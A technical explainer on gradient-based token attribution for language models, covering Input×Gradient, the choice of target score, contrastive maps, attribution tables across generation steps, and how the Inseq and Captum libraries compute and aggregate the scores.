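score of component H = (h_base − h_source) · ∂F/∂h, with the gradient taken in the base run

Here h_base is the component's activation for the first prompt and h_source is its activation for the second. If the component is a token's embedding and h_source is zero, the estimate is the ordinary Input×Gradient score. In attribution patching, the source activation usually comes from a real text, which avoids some of the problems with zero vectors. The estimate still assumes that the gradient stays constant between h_base and h_source.

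Arora and colleagues used a benchmark to compare several ways of ranking components. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked components intact, replaces the activations of the rest with those from the other prompt, and measures how much of the model's original behaviour remains. Their own method, which learns the ranking by training on such replacements, did significantly better than every other method they tested, including Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients.

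Geva and colleagues used a version of Input×Gradient with a zero reference to trace a fact through the layers of GPT-2 and GPT-J. In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete with "Apple", the positions of "Beats Music" kept high scores until deep into the network, while the word "owned" mattered only in the first few layers. By the end of the network, nearly all the score was at the final position, the only one that feeds the next token's logits. Across many such prompts, the subject stayed relevant for about two thirds of the network's depth. This agreed with separate experiments in which the researchers put representations from early layers into later ones.

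### Dot product or norm

The name "Input×Gradient" is also used for a calculation other than the dot product. The dot product sums the entry-by-entry products of embedding and gradient. Geva and colleagues instead take the L2 norm of these products, so their scores have no sign, and then rescale the scores to sum to one across the tokens.

In the toy model, the products are (2, 0) for A and (0, −2) for B. The dot products are +2 and −2, but both norms are 2, so each token gets 0.5 after rescaling. This hides that A contributes positively to the output and B negatively. The scores sum to one only because of the rescaling, which has nothing to do with completeness.

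The norm can also change the ranking. Suppose a third token has the embedding (1, 1) and the gradient (3, −3), so their product is (3, −3). The dot product is zero because the two effects cancel, so zeroing the token should leave the target score unchanged. Yet the token's norm is 4.24, the highest of the three tokens.

The norm also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the toy embedding space by 45 degrees, and adjusting the model's weights to match, leaves both dot products unchanged. But the norm for A falls from 2 to 1.58 while B's stays at 2, so B now ranks above A instead of tying with it. The dot product is therefore the better choice for estimating a token's contribution, since the norm neither estimates the effect of zeroing the token nor measures sensitivity alone.

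Software libraries differ in how they reduce the entry-by-entry product to one score per token. Captum's basic Input×Gradient class returns the product itself and leaves the reduction to the user. Its wrapper for language models sums the entries, which gives the signed dot product. Inseq, an open-source toolkit for attributing the output of text-generating models, uses Captum's classes for the multiplication but takes the L2 norm of the result by default. For the toy prompt, Captum's wrapper would give +2 and −2, while Inseq would give two equal positive scores. Inseq users who want signed scores have to choose a different aggregation function.

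## Which output score is differentiated

Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) note in *Inseq* that the target score for a generated token is usually its logit or probability. It can also be the difference between two candidate tokens' scores, or a number that describes the whole output distribution. The resulting attribution maps can differ because each score measures something different about the output.

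| Target score | Question about the input tokens |
|---|---|
| Logit of a token | What affects the token's raw score? |
| Probability or log-probability | What affects its chances against all the alternatives? |
| Difference between two logits | What favours one token over the other? |
| Most sensitive direction of the distribution | What could change the prediction most, whichever token comes next? |
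| Confidence | What makes the prediction more or less certain? |

### From logits to probabilities

The log-probability of a token y is its logit minus a term that depends on every logit in the vocabulary:

log p_y = z_y − log Σ_v exp(z_v)

By the chain rule, the gradient of the last term is Σ_v exp(z_v)∇z_v divided by Σ_v exp(z_v). That is the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. So

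∇log p_y = ∇z_y − Σ_v p_v ∇z_v

The slope of log p is 1/p, which gives the gradient of the probability itself:

∇p_y = p_y ∇log p_y

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Suppose the only possible continuations are "barking", "crying" and "bark", with the same logits (2, 1 and 0) and therefore the same probabilities (0.67, 0.24 and 0.09) as the earlier toy vocabulary. The table gives invented Input×Gradient scores for two prompt tokens with respect to each logit, and the scores for "barking" that the two formulas produce from them.

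| Target score | "dog" | "from" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "barking" | 2 | 3 |
| Logit of "crying" | 0 | 3 |
| Logit of "bark" | 2 | −1 |
| Log-probability of "barking" | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Probability of "barking" | 0.33 | 0.24 |

For "from", the weighted average of the three logit scores is 2.64, so its log-probability score is 3 − 2.64 = 0.36. The word raises the logit of "crying" as much as that of "barking", so most of its effect on the "barking" logit doesn't make "barking" more likely. "From" therefore ranks first when the logit is differentiated, while "dog" ranks first when the log-probability is.

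Differentiating probability instead of log-probability never changes how saliency and Input×Gradient rank the input tokens at a single step. It multiplies the gradient at every token by the same positive number, p_y (here 0.67), so all the scores shrink in the same proportion and keep their signs. With Integrated Gradients, the switch can reorder the tokens, because p_y changes along the path from the reference to the real input.

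In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) show a case of this by comparing the two scores on an image classifier. The difference was barely visible with Grad-CAM, which builds a heatmap from gradients at the actual input, but noticeable with a variant that adds up gradients along a path.

### Confident predictions have small gradients

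With only two candidates, the probability of the chosen one depends only on the logit difference d = z_1 − z_2:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Differentiating log p = −log(1 + exp(−d)) with respect to d gives exp(−d) / (1 + exp(−d)), which equals 1 − p. Therefore

∇log p = (1 − p)∇d and ∇p = p(1 − p)∇d

| d | p | Factor for log-probability | Factor for probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
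| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

At d = 5, the gradient of the log-probability is less than 1% of the gradient of d. It can be this small even when the prompt is the reason p is so high, because a small change in d hardly changes p once p is close to 1. For an unlikely token, such as one that the analyst supplies instead of letting the model choose, the gradient of the log-probability is nearly as large as the gradient of d, while the gradient of the probability is only a small fraction of it.

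This scaling does not change the ranking within one step, unless the values become so small that rounding errors matter. A map that rescales its colours at every step hides the effect. But the effect matters when an analyst adds up scores from several steps, because confident steps then count for much less.

A similar formula holds for a full vocabulary:

∇log p_y = (1 − p_y)(∇z_y − Σ_{v≠y} α_v ∇z_v), with α_v = p_v / (1 − p_y)

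The weights α_v are the probabilities of the other tokens, rescaled to sum to one. The log-probability therefore compares y with a weighted average of the other tokens, with more weight on the likelier ones. Wang and Wang proposed this comparison for image classifiers in *Why Not Other Classes?* and showed that, for most gradient methods, differentiating the probability gives the same map up to scale.

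In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated that paper's experiments. On nine image networks, they changed the pixels slightly in the direction of each gradient. Following the logit's gradient raised the logit, while following the weighted comparison's gradient raised the probability and the accuracy. They also tested bird photographs for which a network gave its second-choice species a probability above 0.1. They blurred everything except the areas that Grad-CAM marked as evidence for that species. The second choice's average share of the top two probabilities rose from 0.29 to 0.46 when the map came from the logit, and to 0.76 when it came from the probability. The logit map had evidently kept many areas that supported both species.

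### Logits can all shift together

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, because the softmax divides the common factor out. That amount can depend on the input. For example, if an engineer added one vector c to every row of the matrix that turns the final vector h into logits, every logit would change by c · h, but the model would still give the same probabilities for every text.

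But the logit gradients would change. Suppose the added amount has an Input×Gradient score of 5 for "dog" and 0 for "from". The scores for the logit of "barking" change from 2 and 3 to 7 and 3, which reverses the ranking. The scores for the log-probability stay at 0.49 and 0.36, because the addition also raises the weighted average by the same amount.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that individual logit gradients are "meaningless on their own". Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrate the problem by altering an image classifier so that all its logits depend strongly on one corner of an internal layer. This can radically change a Grad-CAM heatmap without affecting the probabilities. They point out that the problem could also arise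 without tampering, because two training runs could produce models with the same outputs near an input but very different logit gradients.

Logit maps of ordinary models often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit also reflects how typical the input is of its class. To test this, they trained an image classifier so that the distribution of images implied by its logits matched the real data better. Its gradient maps improved, although its accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. If they are right, a logit map can look convincing because it shows what the class usually looks like, even if it doesn't show what distinguishes that class from the others.

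The log-probability is therefore safer than the logit for explaining why a model chose a token. Lerma and Lucas also generally prefer post-softmax scores, with a possible exception for methods that work poorly when gradients vanish. At a single step, however, vanishing gradients affect only the scale of saliency and Input×Gradient scores.

### Why this token and not that one

Whether an explanation is good often depends on the alternative being considered. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example of Elmo, who drank water because he was thirsty. His thirst explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea. The alternative is called the foil, and an explanation that names one is contrastive.

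*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) applied the idea to text classifiers, and Yin and Neubig extended it to language models. They argue that a next word has to be right in several ways at once, including part of speech, number, tense and meaning, and that an ordinary map mixes the evidence for all of them. Their remedy is to differentiate the difference between the logits of the target y and a foil f:

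g*_i = ∇(z_y − z_f)

Contrastive saliency is the L1 norm of g*_i, and contrastive Input×Gradient is e_i · g*_i. Each needs only one backward pass. Subtracting the foil's Input×Gradient map from the target's gives the same contrastive map, but for saliency the gradients have to be subtracted before taking the norm.

In the example, choosing "barking" over "crying" isolates the evidence about meaning, giving "dog" a score of 2 and "from" a score of 0. Using "bark" as the foil instead isolates the evidence about grammar, so "dog" scores 0 and "from" scores 4. In the real GPT-2 maps, "dog" was evidence for "barking" over "crying", and "stop" was evidence for "barking" over "walking".

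The logit difference equals log p_y − log p_f, because both log-probabilities subtract the same term. Shifts common to all logits cancel, and the factor 1 − p doesn't appear. The difference between the two probabilities, which Sarti and colleagues offer as a target score in Inseq, also ignores common shifts, but it depends on the remaining tokens. For "barking" and "crying", it gives 0.70 for "dog" and 0.15 for "from", although "from" favours neither word.

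### How well contrastive maps work

Yin and Neubig first tested whether the maps find the word that settles a point of grammar. They used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". Here the deciding word is "teenagers". The researchers ranked the tokens by score, took one divided by the rank of the first deciding token, and averaged the results. A method that always puts a deciding token first scores 1. Averaging their published figures over 11 types of sentence gives:

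| Method | GPT-2, plain | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, plain | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Random scores get 0.57 on both models, so the gains are modest. For GPT-Neo, contrastive Input×Gradient is no better than random on average and worse than the plain version on 8 of the 11 types.

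The results vary with the position of the evidence. In sentences such as "Phillip was lifting this mouse", where the deciding word comes just before the target, plain Input×Gradient scored 0.98 on GPT-2 and the contrastive version scored 0.51. Yin and Neubig observe that plain maps usually give the highest score to the token just before the prediction, so the 0.98 may reflect this tendency more than sensitivity to grammar. For most methods, contrast helped more when the evidence was further from the target. The test assumes that the model relies on the word a grammarian would pick, so it measures plausibility more directly than faithfulness.

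In a second experiment, ten graduate students in machine learning saw a prompt and two candidate words and guessed which word GPT-2 had given the higher probability. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with plain Input×Gradient and 65.6% with the contrastive version. Across Input×Gradient and a method that erases words, the contrastive versions raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points over the plain ones, on the border of statistical significance (p = 0.05). When GPT-2's own prediction was wrong, students given contrastive Input×Gradient were right only 52% of the time, close to guessing.

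The maps seem more useful for generating hypotheses. Yin and Neubig grouped thousands of foils by their maps and found, for example, that female pronouns formed a group when the target was "he". In an English-to-French translation, the plain map for the polite "votre" highlighted only English words. With the informal "ton" as the foil, the map also highlighted "Vous" and "pouvez", the polite forms the model had already written.

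Later work suggests that contrast matters less when there are few possible outputs. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) compares plain and contrastive maps for models that sort biographies into five medical occupations and animal descriptions into eight classes. Their rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.99 for RoBERTa, 0.70 to 0.86 for GPT-2 and 0.38 to 0.79 for T5, which produces its answer as text. With two classes it was above 0.99, since evidence for one class is then usually evidence against the other. The maps were also more alike when the model was more certain. Eberle and colleagues expect contrast to help more in text generation, where there are many more possible outputs.

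Choosing a better output score, such as a logit difference, does not fix a poor attribution method. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) compares contrastive methods on grammatical evidence. Two methods that trace the logit difference through the model's internal components did consistently better than the gradient methods. In one example of subject-verb agreement, contrastive saliency and Input×Gradient both missed the evidence and disagreed with each other.

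The analyst also has to choose the foil. The second most likely token is an easy default, but it may be a near-synonym, in which case the map shows only what separates two similar words. *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) describes PECoRe, a procedure that decides where to use contrast by finding the generated tokens whose predictions change when the context is removed. It then uses contrastive attribution to find the parts of the context responsible for the change.

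### Scores for the whole distribution

Sometimes no single token is the right thing to explain, because many continuations would do equally well. Liu and colleagues handle this case with Jacobian Scopes, a family of saliency scores that all start from the model's final vector h. Each Scope picks a direction v in the space of h and takes the L2 norm of the gradient of v · h, treating v as fixed:

S_i = ‖vᵀJ_i‖₂, with J_i = ∂h/∂e_i

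If W is the matrix that maps h to logits, the logit of token y is w_y · h, where w_y is the row of W for y. Choosing v = w_y gives Semantic Scope, the ordinary saliency of a logit.

Fisher Scope concerns the whole output distribution. KL divergence is a natural measure of how much a small change to the input shifts that distribution, but its gradient can't be used here. The divergence is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so it is at its minimum at the actual input, where its gradient is zero and the map would be blank.

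Liu and colleagues therefore use its curvature. If a nudge moves h by a small step u, each token's logit changes by w_v · u. The KL divergence is then about half the variance of these changes, weighted by the tokens' probabilities:

KL ≈ ½ uᵀFu, with F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

F is called the Fisher information matrix. Fisher Scope sets v to u₁, the direction in which a step of given length changes the distribution most. With only two candidates, u₁ points along the difference between their rows in W, so Fisher Scope ranks the input tokens exactly as contrastive saliency does with the L2 norm. With the full vocabulary of Llama 3.2 1B, u₁ accounted for about 37% of the total sensitivity on average over 1,000 passages, and the top ten directions accounted for about 65%.

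One of their examples is a translation of Dante's *Inferno*. The model gave "world" a fairly high probability as the translation of "mondo", and Fisher Scope highlighted the Italian word. For a phrase with no word-for-word English equivalent, the model spread its probability over several phrasings, and the attribution scores were spread over several Italian words. Differentiating a single logit would have explained only one of those phrasings.

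Temperature Scope measures how sensitive the model's confidence is to the input. The logits equal the length of h multiplied by Wĥ, where ĥ is h rescaled to length one. If the direction stays the same, a longer h widens the gaps between the logits and sharpens the distribution. For example, doubling the length turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into 4, 2 and 0, which raises the top probability from 0.67 to 0.87. Temperature Scope sets v = ĥ, which gives the gradient of the length ‖h‖.

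Liu and colleagues recommend Temperature Scope when a model predicts the next number in a series, because the model often spreads its probability over a bell-shaped range of about 20 values. Differentiating the logit of one number, such as "84", would explain only one of those values. When a model continued a chaotic series, Temperature Scope gave high scores to earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one, which suggests that the model was matching patterns.

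Fisher and Temperature Scopes need no target token, and they usually beat older gradient methods in the deletion tests that Liu and colleagues ran. Both scores are norms and so have no sign, which means a token with a high Temperature score may have made the model either more or less confident. Temperature Scope also covers only part of what determines confidence, since a change in the direction of h can sharpen or flatten the distribution too. Differentiating the entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, also accounts for these changes in direction. Inseq offers entropy as a target score.

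## Computing the scores at every generation step

Each of these target scores covers a single prediction, so explaining a whole 200-token response takes 200 target scores, each with its own set of token scores. The attribution table collects these token scores, with one row for each generated token and one column for each preceding token.

### Filling the table

Suppose the prompt has P tokens and the response has T. The procedure is:

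1. Fix the response. The model can write it or the analyst can supply it, but it does not change after this.
2. Join the prompt and the response, look up the embeddings, and run the model forward once over the whole text.
3. Choose a target score F_t for each response token y_t, such as its log-probability.
4. Run one backward pass from each F_t to get the gradient at every earlier token.
5. Reduce each gradient to one number, with a norm for saliency or a dot product for Input×Gradient.
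6. Write the P + t − 1 resulting numbers into row t.

For Input×Gradient, the entry in row t and column i is

a_{t,i} = e_i · ∂F_t/∂e_i

One forward pass over the prompt and the finished response is enough because a transformer produces logits at every position of its input. The logits at the last prompt token predict y_1, the logits at y_1 predict y_2, and so on, so the target score for y_t comes from the position just before it. Generation has to go token by token because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. A finished response is already available in full, so the model can process it in a single parallel pass, which researchers call teacher forcing. *TPA* (2025), a paper on detecting invented facts, notes that its method can do this.

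Supplying the response is useful for studying why a model might give an answer it did not choose. Sarti and colleagues caution that supplied text can be very unlike what the model would write, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

### Why the table is triangular

In a left-to-right model, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The identity of y_t determines which logit to read at step t, but its embedding enters the computation only at the next position. The gradient of F_t with respect to the embeddings of y_t and all later tokens is therefore exactly zero.

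The prompt columns form a full rectangle, while the response columns form a triangle: row 1 has no entries there, row 2 has one, and row 3 has two. The total number of entries is

TP + T(T − 1)/2

A 100-token prompt and a 200-token response produce a table with 20,000 entries for the prompt and 19,900 for the generated prefix. Cells are empty where the token did not yet exist when the model made the prediction, unlike zeros, which mean that the method measured no influence.

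In the second step of the running example, the model has generated y_1, whose embedding is (1, 1), and predicts y_2 from A, B and y_1.

| Token | Embedding | Gradient at step 2 | L2 saliency | Input×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (−1, 0.5) | 1.12 | −1.5 |
| B | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| y_1 | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 2.24 | +3 |

Together with the scores from step 1, this completes the Input×Gradient table:

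| Generated token | A | B | y_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y_1 | +2 | −2 | |
| y_2 | −1.5 | −1 | +3 |

A supports the first output token and works against the second. A's embedding is the same at both steps, but the gradient differs because the target score differs. The largest score at step 2 belongs to a token the model generated.

Sarti and colleagues give a real example. The translation model M2M-100 turned "The teacher loses her job" into the Dutch "De leraar verliest zijn baan", in which "zijn" wrongly means "his". Their Input×Gradient scores, reduced with the L2 norm, are:

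| Generated token | The | teacher | loses | her | job | De | leraar | verliest | zijn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.10 | | | | |
| leraar | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.23 | | | |
| verliest | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | | |
| zijn | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.18 | |
| baan | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

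M2M-100 processes the English sentence in a separate part of the network, the encoder, but its table has the same shape. For "zijn", the English word "teacher" scores only 0.03, while "leraar", which means a male teacher, scores 0.13. This suggests that the model based the gender on the noun it had just generated. But "her" has the highest score in the row, and because the scores are unsigned, they don't show whether "her" made "zijn" more or less likely.

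### What the gradient passes through

A prompt token can influence a later prediction by several routes. At step 3, the logits are computed at the position of y_2. Attention can carry information from A to that position directly or through the hidden state (the vector the model updates at each layer) at B or y_1. Backpropagation adds up the gradient contributions from all these routes.

Take a model with one-number embeddings, a prompt token a, and two generated tokens y_1 and y_2. Let the hidden state at y_1 be h = y_1 + 0.5a, and let the target score at step 3 be

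F_3 = 2a + 3h + y_2

The slope for a is 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5, and the slope for y_1 is 3. The path through the hidden state at the generated position contributes 1.5 of the 3.5, but this counts towards a because the information entered the model there. A prompt token can therefore score highly even if the model reads that token's information from the position of a generated token.

The gradient does not include the choice of the generated token. At step 1, a small change to A shifts the logits slightly but usually leaves the same token most probable. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0, the output switches to the second token only once the gap of 1 between the first two closes. The derivative of the choice is zero everywhere except at the switch, where it is undefined. Random sampling behaves the same way once the random number is fixed, because a small change to the probabilities rarely changes which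 token that number selects.

The score of −1.5 for A at step 2 thus means that setting A's embedding to zero should raise the target score for y_2 by about 1.5 if y_1 stays in place. But zeroing A should also lower the target score for y_1 by about 2, which might be enough for the model to generate a different first token. That token's embedding would probably not be (1, 1), so the gradients at step 2 would no longer apply. Walker and Ewetz describe the score at a single step as the token's direct effect on the output. "Direct" here excludes effects through the choice of earlier output tokens but includes effects through their hidden states.

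The routes through hidden states are also the reason to run a new forward pass after generation. Programs that generate text usually cache intermediate results for earlier positions to save time, without recording the operations that produced them. A backward pass would stop at such a cache and not reach the prompt embeddings.

### Time and memory

The full table takes one forward pass and T backward passes. At the speeds that Liu and colleagues measured on one example, a response of 200 tokens would take 0.069 + 200 × 0.027 ≈ 5.5 seconds. Repeating the forward pass for every token would raise this to about 19 seconds. Both estimates are rough because each pass takes longer on a longer text.

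The difference may be smaller in practice, because a program that repeats the forward pass can cut the text off just before y_t. With a prompt of 100 tokens and a response of 200, it processes about 200 positions per step on average. A standard backward pass through the shared computation covers about 300, including later positions where every gradient is zero.

Either way, the time grows with the number of rows. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), whose method adds second derivatives, reports the same roughly linear growth with the number of target tokens, even though the method reuses the forward pass. To explain a single wrong word, an analyst needs only that word's row, which takes one backward pass.

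Computing a total for the whole response takes much less computation than filling in the table. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so the program can add up the log-probabilities of all the response tokens and run one backward pass from the total. *ABLE* (2026) uses this shortcut to compute Input×Gradient scores for the possible answers to multiple-choice questions. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) compares the computation required for a model that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning about an image. A gradient method needs one forward and one backward pass for the total, while removing 50 regions of the image one at a time takes 50 forward passes. Finding how the total divides among the 2,000 tokens would still take 2,000 backward passes.

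Memory is often the tighter limit. Backpropagation needs intermediate values from every layer, and PyTorch, the library that Inseq and Captum run on, discards them by default after the first backward pass. If a model has 32 layers and each layer stores 15 vectors per token, each made up of 4,096 two-byte numbers, these values take up about 4 megabytes per token, or 4 gigabytes for a text of 1,000 tokens, on top of the model's weights. Repeating the forward pass at each step barely lowers peak memory use, because the last step covers almost the whole text. The program can instead store fewer values and recompute the rest during each backward pass, which takes more time.

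The gradients also take up space. In the example with 100 prompt tokens and 200 response tokens, the table has 39,900 entries. If each embedding has 4,096 dimensions, storing every gradient value at four bytes would take about 650 megabytes, whereas the reduced scores take 0.16 megabytes, so it helps to reduce each row to scores as soon as its backward pass finishes.

Sarti and colleagues describe two ways to fit larger models into memory with Inseq. One stores each weight in 4 or 8 bits, and the other spreads the computation across several machines. In an earlier small manual check, they found little difference between 8-bit and full-precision attributions. Storing the weights in fewer bits does not by itself reduce the memory needed for intermediate values, which grows with the length of the text.

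### How Inseq and Captum do it

Neither library uses the shared forward pass for its gradient methods. Inseq generates the response with the model, unless the user supplies one, and then goes through it token by token. At each step it cuts the text off before the token to be explained and calls a gradient method from Captum, such as saliency or Input×Gradient. It then merges the results into one table with a column for each generated token. The user can set start and end positions to explain only part of the response.

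By default, Inseq differentiates the token's probability. It keeps the score for every embedding entry until the user displays the table or asks for a summary. In the introductory tutorial, a translation with 13 source tokens, 12 output tokens and 512 entries per embedding gives 79,872 scores. The default L2 norm reduces these to 156, and Inseq then rescales them to sum to one for each output token.

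Inseq always scores the generated prefix along with the prompt for models without a separate encoder, which include most current chatbots. For encoder-decoder models such as M2M-100, it scores only the source text unless the user asks for the prefix too. According to the documentation, leaving out the prefix misrepresents overall input importance, because the prefix is part of the input.

Captum's wrapper for gradient methods also runs the model again for each token. If the user supplies no response, the model generates up to 25 tokens, choosing the most probable one each time. At each step, the wrapper appends the response tokens so far to the prompt, differentiates the log-probability of the next one, and sums each token's scores over its embedding entries. It then deletes the scores for the response tokens, so the table has columns only for the prompt. It also returns the sum of the rows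 as a score for the whole response. The wrapper supports Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients, but not plain saliency.

If the toy gradients are those of the log-probability, the two libraries would show these Input×Gradient scores by default:

| Library and generated token | A | B | y_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum, y_1 | +2 | −2 | |
| Captum, y_2 | −1.5 | −1 | deleted |
| Inseq, y_1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | |
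| Inseq, y_2 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.42 |

Inseq's use of the probability makes no difference here because the rescaling cancels the extra factor p. The Captum row for y_2 contains only negative scores and omits the +3 for the model's own first token. The Inseq row includes that token but doesn't show that A and B counted against the output.

A shared forward pass can also give slightly different numbers from a step-by-step calculation. Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* documentation mentions this for methods that alter the prompt and rerun the model, where the user can choose either approach. One pass is more efficient, but the logits may differ slightly because of internal mechanisms such as caching. These small discrepancies do not mean that either table is wrong.

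### Five choices behind a set of scores

The two libraries differ in which score they differentiate and which tokens they report. Nguyen argues that scores for a generative model have no fixed meaning until the analyst states such choices, and proposes an "Attribution Contract" with five parts. For a map that explains "noir" in the earlier translation by scoring only the English prompt, they would be:

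| Part of the contract | Choice for "noir" |
|---|---|
| Score | Log-probability of "noir" |
| What stays fixed | The generated prefix "Le chien est" |
| Output to explain | The token "noir" |
| Generation process | One token at a time, from left to right |
| Eligible features | The prompt tokens |

The definition of the scores includes the generation process because some language models do not generate text from left to right. A masked diffusion model, for example, starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds, so it has no single next token to explain.

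Changing these choices gives other kinds of explanation. A local next-token explanation scores both the prompt and the prefix and keeps nothing fixed. A prompt-conditioned explanation keeps the prefix fixed and scores only the prompt. A span-level explanation also scores only the prompt, but for the whole response at once.

Nguyen classifies Inseq and Captum as typically giving local next-token explanations of the log-probability. This does not quite match their defaults, since Inseq differentiates the probability and Captum's gradient wrapper removes the prefix from the result.

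A source document may have influenced an invented fact even when most of the fact's score is on the model's own earlier words. The document may have shaped those words, and parts of it may also have influenced the invented fact itself. Concluding from the score that the document did not matter is what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy, which comes from confusing the first two kinds of explanation. The two kinds call for different remedies, one addressing how the model continues its own text and the other addressing a passage in the source.

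### How much score the prefix receives

Nguyen measured the prefix's share with OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The prompts were 120 questions from Natural Questions Open, a public set of factual questions. The model gave answers of up to 16 tokens, always choosing the most probable token. Nguyen then applied Integrated Gradients to the logit of each answer token, with zero embeddings as the reference, and added up the absolute scores:

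| Part of the input | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Generated prefix | 29% |
| Question | 25% |
| System prompt | 10% |
| Chat-template tokens | 36% |

The system prompt holds general instructions, and the template tokens mark where each part of a conversation begins and ends. Much of the template's share of the score was on the start-of-text marker, which carries no content. If we exclude the template tokens, the prefix had about 45% of the remaining score and the question had 39%.

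The prefix is short in this experiment. It grows from empty at the first step to at most 15 tokens at the last, so it averages 7.5 tokens for the longest answers. The study does not show how the shares change in longer responses, but they can change quickly within a response. In an example from Sarti and colleagues, a model continues "To innovate one should" with "think outside the box". "Innovate" has 70% of the score for "think" but only 15% for "box", where most of the score is on the earlier words of the phrase.

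### Which results carry over to plain gradients

Nguyen also tested whether excluding the prefix changes the ranking of the prompt tokens. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.63. On average, the rankings shared 56% of their top five prompt tokens.

This result depends on Integrated Gradients. To exclude the prefix, Nguyen kept it at its real embeddings along the whole path, whereas in the local explanation it moved from zero to its real value together with the prompt. The two versions therefore compute gradients at different inputs. Consider a target score F = 4cy + 3d, where c and d are prompt tokens, y is the prefix, and each has the value 1:

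| Method | c | d | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, prefix moves | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients, prefix fixed | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Input×Gradient, prefix eligible | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Input×Gradient, prefix not eligible | 4 | 3 | |

Fixing the prefix moves c ahead of d with Integrated Gradients, but excluding it with Input×Gradient or saliency only removes a column. These two methods compute the gradient at each prompt token from the actual input whether or not the prefix is excluded, so the order of the prompt tokens at a single step cannot change. Each prompt token's share does change if the analyst rescales the remaining scores to sum to one.

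In a second experiment, Nguyen kept the output token and the method the same but changed the target score:

| Target scores compared | Spearman correlation | Overlap of top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Switching from the logit to either of the other scores can also change the order of the tokens with plain gradients, as in the "barking" example. But the change could be much larger or smaller than Nguyen's figures, because the study did not test Input×Gradient or saliency.

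The lowest correlation, between log-probability and probability, does not carry over at all. It arises because the factor p between the two gradients changes along the path of Integrated Gradients. Suppose the path has just two points, and two tokens C and D make these contributions to the log-probability score at each:

| Point on the path | p | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 0.01 | 4 | 1 |
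| Real input | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |

Averaging the contributions gives log-probability scores of 2.25 for C and 1 for D. Scoring the probability instead requires multiplying each contribution by p before averaging. This almost removes the halfway point's contribution and gives scores of 0.22 for C and 0.41 for D, so the order reverses. Plain Input×Gradient uses only the real input. It gives C and D scores of 0.5 and 1 for the log-probability and 0.4 and 0.8 for the probability, so D ranks first in both cases.

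## Combining the steps into one map

An attribution table with 39,900 entries is too large to read, and most people want one score for each part of the prompt. Step aggregation is the rule that combines the table's rows into those scores. Sarti and colleagues call the aggregation of attribution scores a "fundamental but often overlooked step". Two reasonable rules can rank the same tokens in opposite orders, even if every entry in the table is correct.

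### Signed scores add up

A token's embedding e_i is the same at every step, so its Input×Gradient scores add up just as its gradients do:

Σ_t a_{t,i} = Σ_t e_i · ∂F_t/∂e_i = e_i · ∂(Σ_t F_t)/∂e_i

Each column in the table therefore sums to the Input×Gradient score for the sum of the target scores, so one backward pass from the log-probability of the whole response gives every column total.

In the running example, A's gradients at the two steps are (1, 0) and (−1, 0.5), which add up to (0, 0.5). The dot product of this sum with A's embedding, (2, 1), is 0.5, which is also the sum of A's two scores, +2 and −1.5. B's gradients add up to (0, 3), and the dot product with B's embedding, (1, −1), is −3, which is the sum of B's two scores, −2 and −1.

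The totals mean the same thing as single-step scores. If the toy target scores are log-probabilities, zeroing A's embedding should lower the log-probability of the response by about 0.5, and zeroing B's should raise it by about 3. These estimates hold the response fixed, so they leave out any influence A and B had on the choice of y_1. Walker and Ewetz show examples in which scores from the answer's rows alone miss a prompt sentence that the answer depends on.

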